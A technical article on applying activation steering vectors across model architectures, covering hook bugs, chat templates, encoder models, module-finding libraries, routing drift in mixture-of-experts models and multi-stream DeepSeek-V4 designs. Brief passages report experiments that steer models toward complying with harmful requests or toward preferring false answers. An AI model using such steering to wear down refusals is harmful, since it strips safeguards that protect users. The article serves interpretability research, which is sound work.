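A hook written for tuples might run `output[0].add_(alpha * v)`, which edits the tuple's first item in place. That item holds the activations of every prompt in the batch. If the output is a tensor instead, `output[0]` holds only the first prompt's activations, so the hook steers that prompt and leaves the others unchanged, without raising an error. A test with a single prompt would not reveal the bug, because that prompt is the whole batch.

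The opposite mismatch tends to cause a more obvious failure. An NVIDIA example failed outright because its custom Llama block still returned a tuple after the library began expecting a tensor. A GitHub contributor, sbhavani (2026), repaired it in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*.

Checking for both types is safer than relying on a version number, since both can occur in one model. In OLMo 2's code, the block returns a tensor, while the attention module inside it returns a tuple of its output and the attention weights. This hook handles either:

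```python
def make_hook(edit):                      # edit = alpha * v
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        if isinstance(output, tuple):
            return (output[0] + edit,) + output[1:]
        return output + edit
    return hook
```

### Chat templates and the first token

The text that reaches the model also varies by family. A chat template wraps each message in special tokens that mark the speaker and the end of the turn. Llama 3's template ends the prompt with a marker and a blank line, while Qwen's ends with the word "assistant" and a line break. Code that records activations at the last token therefore records them at different tokens in different families, and Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the choice between such tokens could decide whether a vector worked. If prompts in a batch differ in length, the last position may hold padding unless the user pads on the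 left. Gemma 2's template rejects system messages, so contrastive pairs that put the trait in a system prompt need rewriting.

Many chat templates begin with a special token that marks the start of the text. If the user applies the template to get a string and then tokenizes the string with default settings, some tokenizers add a second copy of this token. The model still answers, but its activations differ from those in a normal conversation.

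In many decoders, a few entries of the first token's activation are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical entries. If positive and negative examples start with the same token, its activation is identical in both, because the first token cannot attend to later ones. It still may not cancel when the user averages over all tokens, because the texts can differ in length. If one entry is 1,000 at the first token, it contributes 100 to the average over a 10-token text and 50 to the average over a 20-token text, which leaves a difference of 50. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

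The first token can also cause projection-aware rules to make oversized edits. If its projection on u is 200 and the target is 5, the target rule subtracts 195u, a far larger edit than at any ordinary token. Excluding the first position from steering as well is usually safer. Qwen's tokenizer adds no start marker, so that position holds an ordinary word or a chat marker.

### Encoder-decoder and encoder-only models

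An encoder-decoder model such as Google's T5 has two stacks of blocks, and both accept hooks. The encoder reads the whole input once and produces an output E. The decoder then writes the answer token by token, and each of its blocks has an extra step called cross-attention, which reads E:

h′ = h + Attention(N₁(h))

h″ = h′ + CrossAttention(N₂(h′), E)

h_next = h″ + MLP(N₃(h″))

A hook on a decoder block works much as it does in Llama and runs for every new token. A hook on an encoder block runs once per input and affects every step of the answer through the encoder's output, E. The user must attach it before the encoder runs, because the decoder reuses E afterwards. Averaging activations over tokens seems more natural than recording only the last input token, because encoder tokens attend in both directions and each can carry information about the whole text.

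Encoder-only models such as BERT produce a label, a filled-in blank or a text embedding instead of a continuation, so steering shifts those outputs. BERT also normalises the stream itself:

h′ = N₁(h + Attention(h))

h_next = N₂(h′ + MLP(h′))

In post-norm models such as BERT, a hook on a block's output still adds exactly αv, but the next block's first norm then normalises the whole stream, including the addition. Suppose the stream is (1, 1), the hook adds (6, 0), and the next attention module writes nothing. BERT's LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4 from (7, 1) and divides by the standard deviation of 3, which gives (1, −1) before any learned parameters are applied. Because the added vector does not keep its original length, steering strengths from a Llama-style decoder are a poor guide here. Newer encoders such as ModernBERT avoid this problem by normalising module inputs instead of the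 stream.

Tools support encoder-only and encoder-decoder models less consistently than decoder-only ones. TransformerLens has adapters for T5 and BERT, while Dumas lists encoder-decoder support as future work for nnterp. Published steering research also concentrates on decoder-only models, so it is clearer that hooks work on encoders than how well steering works on them.

### Finding the right module

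The simplest solution is to write the path to the layer by hand, such as model.transformer.h[6] for GPT-2 or model.model.layers[13] for Llama. This needs no extra library and leaves the original model untouched. It is probably the best choice for one or two families. A project that covers ten families has to maintain ten sets of paths and handle any changes in what the modules return.

Automatic layer matching replaces the list of paths with a guess. The steering-vectors library uses the fact that PyTorch can list the name of every module in a model. The procedure has four steps:

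1. Take each name that contains a block number, such as transformer.h.7.attn.
2. Replace the number with a placeholder, which gives transformer.h.{num}.attn.
3. Count how many names fit each resulting pattern.
4. Choose the most frequent pattern, and the shortest one if there is a tie.

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, so the name patterns for the block, its attention and its MLP each occur 12 times. The shortest pattern, transformer.h.{num}, is the block. The library searches only names containing "attn" or "attention" to find the attention, and only names containing "mlp" to find the MLP.

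The method finds blocks in GPT-2, Llama and Pythia without family-specific code, but it relies on naming conventions. InternLM2 calls its MLP feed_forward, so a search for "mlp" finds nothing. In T5, the encoder and decoder patterns can tie in both count and length. In a model with vision, the method would choose the image encoder if it had more blocks than the language model. Matching by name also doesn't show whether a norm follows a module. Printing the chosen path before steering takes a second and reveals most wrong matches.

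*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes nnsight, which wraps every module of a PyTorch model and exposes its inputs, outputs and gradients. It supports everything ordinary hooks can do, including on custom architectures. Standard interfaces give the same point in different models the same name, but nnsight keeps the original names and output types, so the user still has to know that GPT-2 stores its blocks in `transformer.h`.

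nnterp adds the missing uniformity on top of nnsight. It renames modules to a common scheme, so model.layers_output[5] reads or sets the output of block 5 in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, whether the block returns a tuple or a tensor. Dumas gives the coverage as 16 architecture families in one place and 21 in another, and lists 26 tested model classes. The classes for Pythia and OLMo 2 are not among them. An unlisted model may still work, and users can supply their own names for its modules.

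When a model loads, nnterp checks that outputs have the expected shapes and that interventions change the result, among other things. Dumas reports that these checks caught the tuple change on the day it appeared. According to the nnterp documentation, an untested architecture that loads successfully probably works, though Dumas cautions that subtle bugs may remain.

TransformerLens used to rebuild every model in its own code, which gave uniform hooks but made new families slow to add. Version 3.0 wraps the Hugging Face model instead. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen families when version 2.0 was released. The project's current description gives more than 50 architecture families. Each new family needs an adapter, a Python class that records the model's settings, maps its modules to standard names and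 converts weights where necessary (TransformerLens, *Architecture Adapter Specification*).

TransformerLens 3 can also change the activations that existing code records. By default, earlier versions merged some norm gains into neighbouring weights and centred the weights that write to the stream. According to the migration guide, version 3 keeps the raw weights unless the user calls enable_compatibility_mode(). In a LayerNorm model such as GPT-2, centring subtracts the mean from every activation. The model's output stays the same because LayerNorm would subtract the mean anyway, but a steering vector recorded in one mode can differ in length from one recorded in the other. A steering strength chosen for one length may then need adjusting.

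A wrapped model does not always match the original exactly. For the first OLMo, the TransformerLens adapter skips a step that limits extreme entries in the queries, keys and values, because the step conflicts with some hooks. According to the documentation, the limit rarely takes effect.

| Approach | Coverage | What the user still has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten paths | Any model whose code the user has read | Paths and output types after each library update |
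| Automatic matching | Most models with conventional names | Whether the match is the intended stack and module |
| nnsight | PyTorch models in general | Original names and output types |
| nnterp | 26 tested model classes, and others that pass its checks | Where norms sit |
| TransformerLens 3 | More than 50 architecture families | Weight processing and where norms sit |

Hook points with the same name are not always equivalent across model families. The attention output that nnterp exposes goes straight into the residual stream in a Llama block, but passes through a norm first in a Gemma 2 block. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* is ambiguous about a similar hook, attn.hook_out, which it lists both as the attention output and as the residual stream after attention, which also includes everything that was already in the stream. The block's output has a clear meaning in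 all of these tools, so the choice of tool for steering there is mostly a matter of convenience.

### A test for a new model

Whatever the tool, a short test can show whether the edit arrives as intended. A zero vector must change nothing, a large vector must change the output, and the activation after the hook must differ from the unsteered one by exactly αv. The code below uses the hook from above and a batch of at least two prompts. It reads the activation where block L + 1 receives it, which confirms that the model passes the edited value on:

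```python
def run(edit):
    seen = []
    steer = blocks[L].register_forward_hook(make_hook(edit))
    watch = blocks[L + 1].register_forward_pre_hook(
        lambda module, inputs: seen.append(inputs[0].clone()))
    logits = model(**batch).logits
    steer.remove(); watch.remove()
    return seen[0], logits

plain = model(**batch).logits
h_zero, zero = run(0 * v)
h_steered, _ = run(alpha * v)
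_, large = run(100 * alpha * v)

assert torch.equal(zero, plain)
assert not torch.allclose(large, plain)
assert (h_steered - h_zero - alpha * v).abs().max() < 1e-3
```

If the zero vector changes the output, the hook is probably returning the wrong type or dropping part of a tuple. If the large vector changes nothing, the hook is on a module that the model doesn't use, or its return value is discarded. The last check is the strictest and fails when the hook reaches only the first prompt, when a norm rescales the vector, or when the user has attached the same hook twice.

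The test should run in 32-bit precision. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers around 100 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.1 to an entry of 100 has no effect. Even in 32 bits, the very large entries of the first token may require a looser tolerance. The code also assumes the model passes the stream to each block as its first positional argument, which a few implementations may not do.

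Some model-loading errors can go unnoticed until the model generates text. TransformerLens describes a problem loading Apple's OpenELM under version 5 of Transformers, in which the mask that hides future tokens came out as zeros. Single forward passes looked correct, but generated text degenerated immediately. Generating a short unsteered answer is therefore a useful check before attributing bad text to the steering vector.

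A second run can count how often the hook fires. With ordinary decoding, an answer of 20 tokens should produce 20 calls, one for the whole prompt and one for each generated token except the last. After the first call, the hook normally receives only the newest token, because the model caches its computations for earlier ones. That token is at position 0 of a sequence of length one, so a hook that edits position 5 has nothing to edit, and a hook that skips position 0 to protect the prompt's first token will skip every generated token.

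## What changes in mixture-of-experts models?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the MLP in most blocks with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Attention and the residual stream work as in an ordinary (dense) transformer, so the hooks from the previous section still add exactly αv to the stream. But the vector may have less effect, because it also changes the numbers used to choose experts. Tokens can then pass through different experts than the examples did when the user recorded the vector.

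### How the router chooses

The router is a matrix R with one row per expert. It multiplies an input h, which in most models is the normalised residual stream, and the results decide which experts run:

p = softmax(Rh)

S = the k experts with the largest p

output = Σ over e in S of wₑ fₑ(h)

Here fₑ(h) is the output of expert e and wₑ is its weight. Some models use pₑ as the weight, and others rescale the chosen experts' probabilities to sum to 1. Many models also have shared experts, which bypass the router and process every token. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that designers intend shared experts to capture common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise.

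The number of experts varies widely across models. The table shows configurations that *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) and *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) list for the open-weight models used in their steering experiments.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Always active | Active / total parameters (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
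| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 shared expert | 3 / 35 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | None | 3.3 / 30.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | A parallel dense branch | 4 / 26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 | 128 | 4 | None | 5.1 / 120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | None | 3.6 / 21 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 16 | 2 | None | 6.6 / 42 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 shared experts | 2.4 / 15.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | None | 12.9 / 46.7 |

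*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) is the source for the entry on Gemma's dense branch, and it also reports shared experts in GLM-4.7-Flash and two Nemotron models. The first block of DeepSeek-V2-Lite has an ordinary MLP and no router, so code that expects a router in every block fails there.

### How a vector changes the choice

Adding αv to the router's input shifts the scores by αRv:

R(h + αv) = Rh + αRv

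For example, a layer might have four experts and use two per token. A token's activation is h = (3, 1, 2), and the user adds the steering vector v = (0, 1, 2) with strength α = 1.

| Expert | Row of R | Score before | Shift | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | +1 | −1 |

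Without steering, the token goes to experts 1 and 3, with rescaled weights of 73% and 27%. Steering replaces expert 3 with expert 2, which receives the same 27% weight.

As the steering strength α rises past 0.5, where experts 2 and 3 have equal scores, the token switches abruptly from expert 3 to expert 2. A small increase in strength usually causes a small change in the next layer of a dense model, but in an MoE model it can replace an expert, so a sweep over strengths may give less regular results.

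When a hook adds the vector to the residual stream, the normalization before the router rescales the vector and the original activation together, so the shift in the router logits is not exactly αRv.

Changes in routing can also accumulate, since different experts add different outputs to the residual stream, which later routers take as input. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between steered and unsteered router scores on Mixtral as 1 minus their cosine similarity. It grew from about 0.001 in early layers to about 0.1 in late ones. Their method added a vector at 20 of the 32 layers, so the growth reflects repeated edits as well as accumulation.

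A more direct test compared steering with and without changes in routing. On Mixtral, four existing steering methods had an average success rate of 9.5%, which rose to 51.8% when the model was held to the expert choices of the unsteered run. This is good evidence that routing drift, rather than a poor vector, caused most of the failure, though the test covered only one model.

### Topic and behaviour in the router

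Zhang and colleagues argue that routing depends more on what a query is about than on how the model responds. This matters because holding the routing fixed would make steering harder if each behaviour needed its own experts. They gave three models the same query followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared which eight experts received the most weight in each layer. On average, the refusal and the compliant answer shared 7.2 to 7.9 of the eight experts, while refusals of two different queries shared 5.3 to 6.7.

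One experiment compared coding and translation requests, with and without a prefix that induces refusal. Differences in routing were measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Adding the prefix gave divergences of 0.01 and 0.03 in the two tasks, while switching between coding and translation gave 0.41.

This second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because differences in wording could explain much of the gap. The researchers measured routing only on the tokens of the original request, which were the same with and without the prefix. The coding and translation requests, however, contained different words and partly different languages, since the translations were between Cherokee and English. The refusal test avoids this problem, because two refusals probably resemble each other in wording more than a refusal resembles a compliant answer, yet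 the two refusals differed more in routing.

Routing carries some information about behaviour. Wang and colleagues split the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B into sentences or clauses and labelled each with one of six behaviours, such as planning or checking earlier work. A linear probe on one layer's 128 router scores predicted the label of a single token with a macro-F1 of 0.608 (1 is perfect). A probe on all 2,048 numbers of the residual stream reached 0.658, and combining the router scores of nine layers matched it. Predictions for whole segments were almost as accurate when the first five tokens were left out, so the probe was not just recognising opening phrases such as "Wait".

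### Keeping the routing fixed

RARE, short for router-agnostic representation engineering, removes the part of a vector that the router can detect. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of R. The method replaces v with

v′ = v − QQᵀv

This puts v′ in the null space of R, the set of vectors that R maps to zero, so adding it at the router's input leaves every score unchanged. In the example above, the rows of R are nonzero only in their first two entries, so the projection turns (0, 1, 2) into (0, 0, 2) and the token stays with experts 1 and 3. Those experts still receive a changed input, so the vector can affect their output.

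Zhang and colleagues make the edit at the router's input. A user who adds the vector to the residual stream before an RMSNorm must include the norm's gains in the projection:

```python
W = (router.weight * norm.weight).float()   # experts × d, with the norm's gains
Q = torch.linalg.qr(W.T).Q                  # d × experts
v_safe = v - Q @ (Q.T @ v)                  # W @ v_safe is close to zero
```

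The norm can then only multiply all scores by the same factor. If the router has no bias terms, it still selects the same experts, though their weights may become more even or less even. This holds when the vector is added between attention and the router. If the hook is on the previous block's output, the vector also enters attention, whose output may change the scores.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, R has 128 rows and 2,048 columns, so the projection removes at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions, or 6.25%. A random vector would keep about √(1 − 0.0625) = 97% of its length. A behaviour vector could lose more, because training shapes the router's rows to distinguish kinds of tokens, and a behaviour vector also points from one kind of text to another. If 64% of the vector's squared length lay in those 128 dimensions, the projection would leave 60% of its length. Wang and colleagues' probes make such an overlap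 plausible, since 128 scores held most of the behavioural information that a linear probe could find in the stream. A higher α can restore the vector's length but not the components that the projection removed.

The condition Rv′ = 0 is also stricter than necessary. Adding the same amount to every router score doesn't change the softmax output, and many small shifts in the scores don't change which experts are in the top k. The projection also removes the components that cause only these harmless shifts.

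One projection can't protect the whole network, because every layer has its own router. A vector that stays in the stream of Qwen3-30B-A3B meets up to 48 routers with 128 rows each, or 6,144 rows in total. Since the stream has only 2,048 dimensions, there may be no nonzero vector that all the routers ignore. The blocks also transform the edit in nonlinear ways. RARE therefore makes a correction at selected later layers:

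h_corrected = h_clean + (I − QQᵀ)(h_steered − h_clean)

Here h_clean is the router's input at the same layer and token in a run without steering. The correction keeps only the differences from the clean run that the router ignores. If the clean input is (3, 1, 2) and the steered one is (2, 2, 5), the toy router above would receive (3, 1, 5) and give the same scores as in the clean run. On Mixtral, the full method reduced the distance between clean and steered scores to below 0.00001 in most later layers.

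The correction requires an unsteered pass over the same tokens. During generation, that probably means running a second, unsteered computation alongside the steered one, with its own cache, for as long as steering continues. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, RARE adds vectors at 30 of the 48 layers and applies the correction at 37.

### How well RARE works

Zhang and colleagues tested RARE on six models: Phi-mini-MoE, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, they counted how often the true answer was the most probable candidate (MC1). CounterFact tests whether an edit can make a model prefer a specified false answer when given a factual prompt (efficacy) while keeping the right answer to a neighbouring prompt (locality). The table gives averages over the six models. "Ordinary steering" is a PCA-based method without routing protection.

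| | TruthfulQA MC1 | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary steering | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| RARE with a difference of means | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| RARE with its best estimator | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

The best estimator adjusts the difference of means for how much the positive and negative examples vary. It accounts for much of RARE's improvement on TruthfulQA, which was 17.6 points with this estimator and 5.5 with the plain difference of means.

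The CounterFact result looks much less impressive once locality is included. On about three-quarters of the neighbouring prompts, the edited model no longer preferred the right answer. The vectors seem to have promoted the false answer almost regardless of the question, which would make high efficacy easy to achieve.

Neither benchmark measures the effect of the projection on its own. Only a test of compliance with harmful requests compares the same vector with and without routing protection, and in that test the protection helped on all six models. The evidence for RARE therefore comes mainly from this result and the Mixtral comparison.

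Zhang and colleagues suggest that shared experts may make ordinary steering more robust, because they keep running when the routed experts change. The evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only one of the six models with shared experts, gained 23 points from ordinary steering on CounterFact efficacy, but Phi-mini-MoE gained 25 points without shared experts. On TruthfulQA, ordinary steering did not help DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

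### Steering by switching experts

Other methods change the routing deliberately. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) introduced one such method, SteerMoE, in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*. It runs pairs of inputs that show opposite behaviours and compares how often each expert is active. It then switches an expert on by raising its score just above the highest in the layer, or off by lowering its score below all the others. Across six models, Fayyaz and colleagues report improvements of up to 20% in safety and up to 27% in faithfulness.

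Wang and colleagues used the same switch to shorten reasoning. They used separate development problems to select experts associated with particular behaviours, then tested the settings on four models and four benchmarks. The number of generated tokens fell in all 16 combinations, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never dropped by more than 0.5 percentage points. A prompt asking for concise reasoning saved fewer tokens in every case.

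The most effective edit suppressed planning experts, and its benefit came almost entirely after the model had reached its first answer. In Qwen3.6, the first answer appeared after a median of 8% of the reasoning, and most planning sentences came later, as the model started new rounds of checking. Wang and colleagues split each reasoning trace at the first answer and applied the edit only before or only after that point. Applied before, it made almost no difference: the model reached its first answer after 422 tokens instead of 441. Applied after, it produced the full reduction in tokens and raised accuracy from 84% to 97% on 100 problems.

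To search for the experts, Te Lintelo and colleagues train a small surrogate network to predict a behaviour from a prompt's router scores. They then use gradient descent to find a sparse set of score changes that alters the network's prediction. Adding these changes to the router scores of seven MoE models raised the share of political questions on which the models took no position from 31.8% to 75.4%. The share of other questions the models declined changed by at most 4.5%.

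Experts also affect which language a model writes in. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) blocked late-layer experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used mainly for one language. On maths problems, the share of answers in the intended language fell from 90.9% to 56.9%, averaged over eight languages, while average accuracy fell by only 6 points. They also tried to improve performance by steering middle-layer routing towards experts associated with English, but this raised average maths accuracy in six other languages by only 1.9 points.

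### What routing controls

These successes show that changing the routing can change behaviour, but they don't show that a behaviour vector has to work through routing. Two causal studies address this question by changing the router's scores while keeping the text the same.

Du and colleagues asked nine MoE models whether a step in a worked solution was correct, and replaced the router scores with scores recorded on a different solution. Replacing the scores at every routed layer shifted the verdict in all nine models, and by more than random changes of equal size. But the correctness of the source step mattered in only one model, where scores from an incorrect step pushed the verdict further towards "incorrect" than scores from a correct step did. When they instead replaced the residual-stream activation at a single layer, the correctness of the source step mattered in eight models. Linear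 probes could detect correctness in the router scores of eight models, but replacing those scores rarely made the verdict reflect it.

The result weakens any argument that a behaviour must depend on routing because a probe can detect it there. It doesn't show that routing is unimportant in general, because replacing an activation changes far more of the computation than replacing router scores does, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

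Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced tokens through chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. After a colon in Python code, they raised the scores of the experts that the model uses for the colon in clock times. The share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for randomly chosen experts. When they applied the same method to religion, religious words became about seven times as likely as with random experts, but their probability was still below 1% and the generated text hardly changed.

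The difference may depend on how much the first few words influence the rest of the answer. A digit makes another digit more likely, so an answer that starts in a digit format can stay in it. Forcing only the first four tokens brought the digit share to 0.60. A single religious word probably has less influence on what follows. This might also explain why expert switching worked for political neutrality, since an answer that begins by declining to take sides tends to continue that way.

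The evidence on single experts is less consistent. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%, the largest effect the paper reports. Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts on 64 prompts per concept and found no reliable difference from matched controls. The model may compensate for one missing expert, which would explain why practical methods usually change many. For example, Wang and colleagues suppressed 200 layer–expert pairs in one setting.

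RARE and expert switching can be reconciled. A vector recorded under one routing pattern may fail when it accidentally produces another, but a carefully chosen change in routing can still be useful. Wang and colleagues' control experiment is consistent with both claims, since suppressing an equal number of random experts made answers longer in 14 of 16 cases and often reduced accuracy. The causal tests favour steering traits and judgements with a vector in the residual stream while leaving the routing unchanged, though switching experts has better support for controlling format, language or the length of reasoning.

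Expert switching is also harder to move between models. Expert 17 in one model has no counterpart in another, and the size of the score change may not carry over either. Qwen3 rescales the chosen experts' weights to sum to 1, but OLMoE, the MoE model in the OLMo family, does not. The score increase that produced digits in Qwen3 therefore raised the total weight of OLMoE's chosen experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the digit share stayed at 0.04. When Athmaram and colleagues restored the original total weight, the digit share rose to 0.28.

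Before adding RARE's second pass, a user can check whether routing drift is a problem by recording which experts the router chooses on the same text with and without the vector. This takes a hook on the router module, which many implementations call `gate` or `router`. If nearly all the chosen experts stay the same, a weak effect probably has another cause, such as the layer or the strength. If many change, the projection is worth trying first because it adds no computation at run time once the user has computed v′.

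## What if a model has several residual streams, or no attention?

Some newer models differ from the design that steering methods assume. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four residual streams for each token, and Mamba carries information between tokens in a recurrent state instead of using attention. Hooks still work on both, but an edit spreads through the model differently.

### How hyper-connections work

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with n streams. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the streams. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, attention and the MLP each update it in this way:

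X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

F stands for the attention or the MLP. The read map A is a row of n numbers that combines the streams into one vector of d numbers, which F processes as in an ordinary transformer. The write map C is a column of n numbers that sets how much of F's output goes to each stream. The n × n matrix B mixes the streams. With one stream and A = B = C = 1, the formula reduces to the usual h′ = h + F(h).

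Training with unrestricted hyper-connections often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. DeepSeek-V4 therefore uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which make B doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. The entries of A lie between 0 and 1 and those of C between 0 and 2, but neither set has to sum to a fixed total. The model computes all three maps from the current streams, so they can differ from token to token.

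### What mixing does to a steering vector

Suppose a hook adds αv to every stream. The mixing step then gives stream i

(Bᵢ₁ + … + Bᵢₙ)αv = αv

because row i sums to 1. The added vector passes through unchanged, however strongly B mixes the streams. The input to F changes too. If s is the sum of A's entries and x̄ = AX/s is the weighted average of the streams, then F receives

AX + sαv = s(x̄ + αv)

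Most designs start F with a norm, which removes the common factor s. F then gets the same input as in an ordinary transformer whose residual stream is x̄ + αv. Adding one vector to all the streams is therefore the closest equivalent to ordinary steering.

If the hook adds αv only to stream j, stream i receives Bᵢⱼαv. Column j of B sums to 1, so the shares still add up to αv. A now determines how much of the edit reaches F, and the shift relative to x̄ is (Aⱼ/s)αv.

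This example has two streams, where B has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and A = (0.9, 0.3). The table gives the shifts as multiples of αv and leaves out what F writes back.

| αv added to | Stream 1 after mixing | Stream 2 after mixing | Input to F, relative to x̄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both streams | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stream 1 only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Stream 2 only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

An edit to stream 1 shifts F's input three times as much as the same edit to stream 2. If the next sublayer has the same B, the shares of a stream 1 edit in streams 1 and 2 become 0.68 and 0.32, and after ten such steps they are almost equal. If B were the identity matrix, the whole edit would stay in stream 1.

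The same algebra covers two of the projection-based rules. If a hook removes the direction u from every stream, the streams still have no component along u after B mixes them. If it sets every stream's projection onto u to a target t, the projections remain t after mixing, because any weighted average of copies of t is t. Editing only one stream is not enough in either case, because B can mix the old component back in from the others.

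These results describe only the added vector. The model computes A, B and C from X, so the edit also changes these maps, and therefore how the model mixes and reads everything else in the streams. DeepSeek-V4 also makes B only approximately doubly stochastic, by normalising its columns and then its rows 20 times. An edit to all streams relies only on the row sums, which should be almost exactly 1 because each round ends with the rows. The column sums may be slightly off.

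The usual hook needs no change if an implementation stores the state as batch × tokens × streams × d, because PyTorch automatically adds a vector of d numbers to every stream. Recording activations at that hook gives a separate difference of means for each stream. The user can average these vectors or add each one to its own stream, in which case B will mix them.

### Which streams trained models use

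In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the three maps in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. They recorded all 86 attention and MLP sublayers on 512 passages of web text of 1,024 tokens each. They then altered the maps without retraining the model and measured the effect on perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) and on six benchmarks.

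Each sublayer relied mainly on about two streams. On a scale from 1 (one stream has all the weight) to 4 (all streams have equal weight), the read maps averaged 2.0 and the write maps 1.8. The dominant stream changed with depth: stream 0 or 1 was dominant in 32 of the 44 read maps in layers 0–21, and stream 2 or 3 in 36 of the 42 in layers 22–42. A vector added only to stream 0 might therefore work well at an early layer but have little effect at a late one.

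The streams mixed mostly in the early layers. The reported averages imply that each stream passed about 9% of its content to the others at each sublayer in layers 0–21, and about 2% in layers 22–42. Replacing B with the identity raised perplexity by only 1.9% in the late layers, compared with 41% in the early layers. So a late edit to one stream should stay mostly in that stream.

The early matrices were also fairly predictable. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each one with its average over tokens, perplexity rose by 0.2%. A user could probably measure the average B once for each sublayer and calculate in advance how an edit to one stream would spread.

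Streams with small write weights can still matter. Keeping only the three largest write weights for each token barely affected the benchmarks. When only two were kept, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change. Multiple-choice questions alone may therefore miss damage caused by editing a single stream.

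After the first layer, the cosine similarity between streams averaged only 0.40. A concept may have a different direction in each stream, which would make one shared v a poor fit. The similarity of whole activations doesn't show whether this is the case, but a user can check by comparing the difference of means from each stream.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller mHC model, with 781 million parameters, and tested its streams. They set two of the four streams to zero at one layer and measured how far the output probabilities moved from normal. They then restored one of the two and measured how much of that change disappeared, averaged over layers.

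| Streams set to zero | Damage undone by restoring one | Damage undone by restoring the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 2 | Stream 0: 81% | Stream 2: 75% |
| 1 and 3 | Stream 1: 67% | Stream 3: 82% |
| 0 and 1 | Stream 0: 84% | Stream 1: 59% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, and that stream 3 can compensate for stream 1 better than stream 1 can for stream 3. The evidence for a special link between 0 and 2 is weak, since restoring stream 0 undid more of the damage when it was paired with stream 1 than with stream 2. In every pair, restoring either stream undid at least 58% of the damage, which suggests that much of the information exists in more than one stream. If so, removing a direction from only one stream would leave copies in others.

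The experiment kept A, B and C at their values from the undamaged run, so it doesn't measure any effect of the damage on the maps. The model was also weak, and it passed a check for knowing the answer on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

A stream's number, like an expert's, has no shared meaning across models, and the overall pattern can differ too. Zhao and colleagues cite work on models with 120 and 360 million parameters in which a single stream dominated throughout. Steering one stream therefore requires measuring the maps again for each model, which is another reason to prefer adding the vector to all the streams.

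The design is still changing. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams with B fixed to the identity, so mixing would never spread an edit from one stream to the others. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, added mHC to a frozen OLMo 2 model and found that some of the learned mixing matrices moved towards the identity. Fixing B to the identity in that model lowered the test loss for every number of streams they tried, from 1.35 to 1.33 with four streams. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next instead uses input-dependent gates to combine four branches, and the derivation above would have to be redone for it.

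### Steering DeepSeek-V4 in practice

No published experiment appears to have added a steering vector to the streams of an mHC model, so the derivation is untested. The closest is an informal test with DwarfStar 4 (DS4), a program for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on local hardware. DS4's *Directional Steering* describes an edit to y, the output of attention or the MLP, before the write map distributes it:

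y′ = y − c(y·u)u

Setting c = 1 removes the component along u, c = −1 doubles it, and c = 2 reverses it. The example computes u for each layer from 100 pairs of prompts that ask for terse or detailed answers. With edits to the MLP outputs, an explanation of database indexes shrank from 136 words to 67 at c = −1, but grew only to 140 at c = 1. An answer about DNS grew from 44 words to 171 at c = 2.

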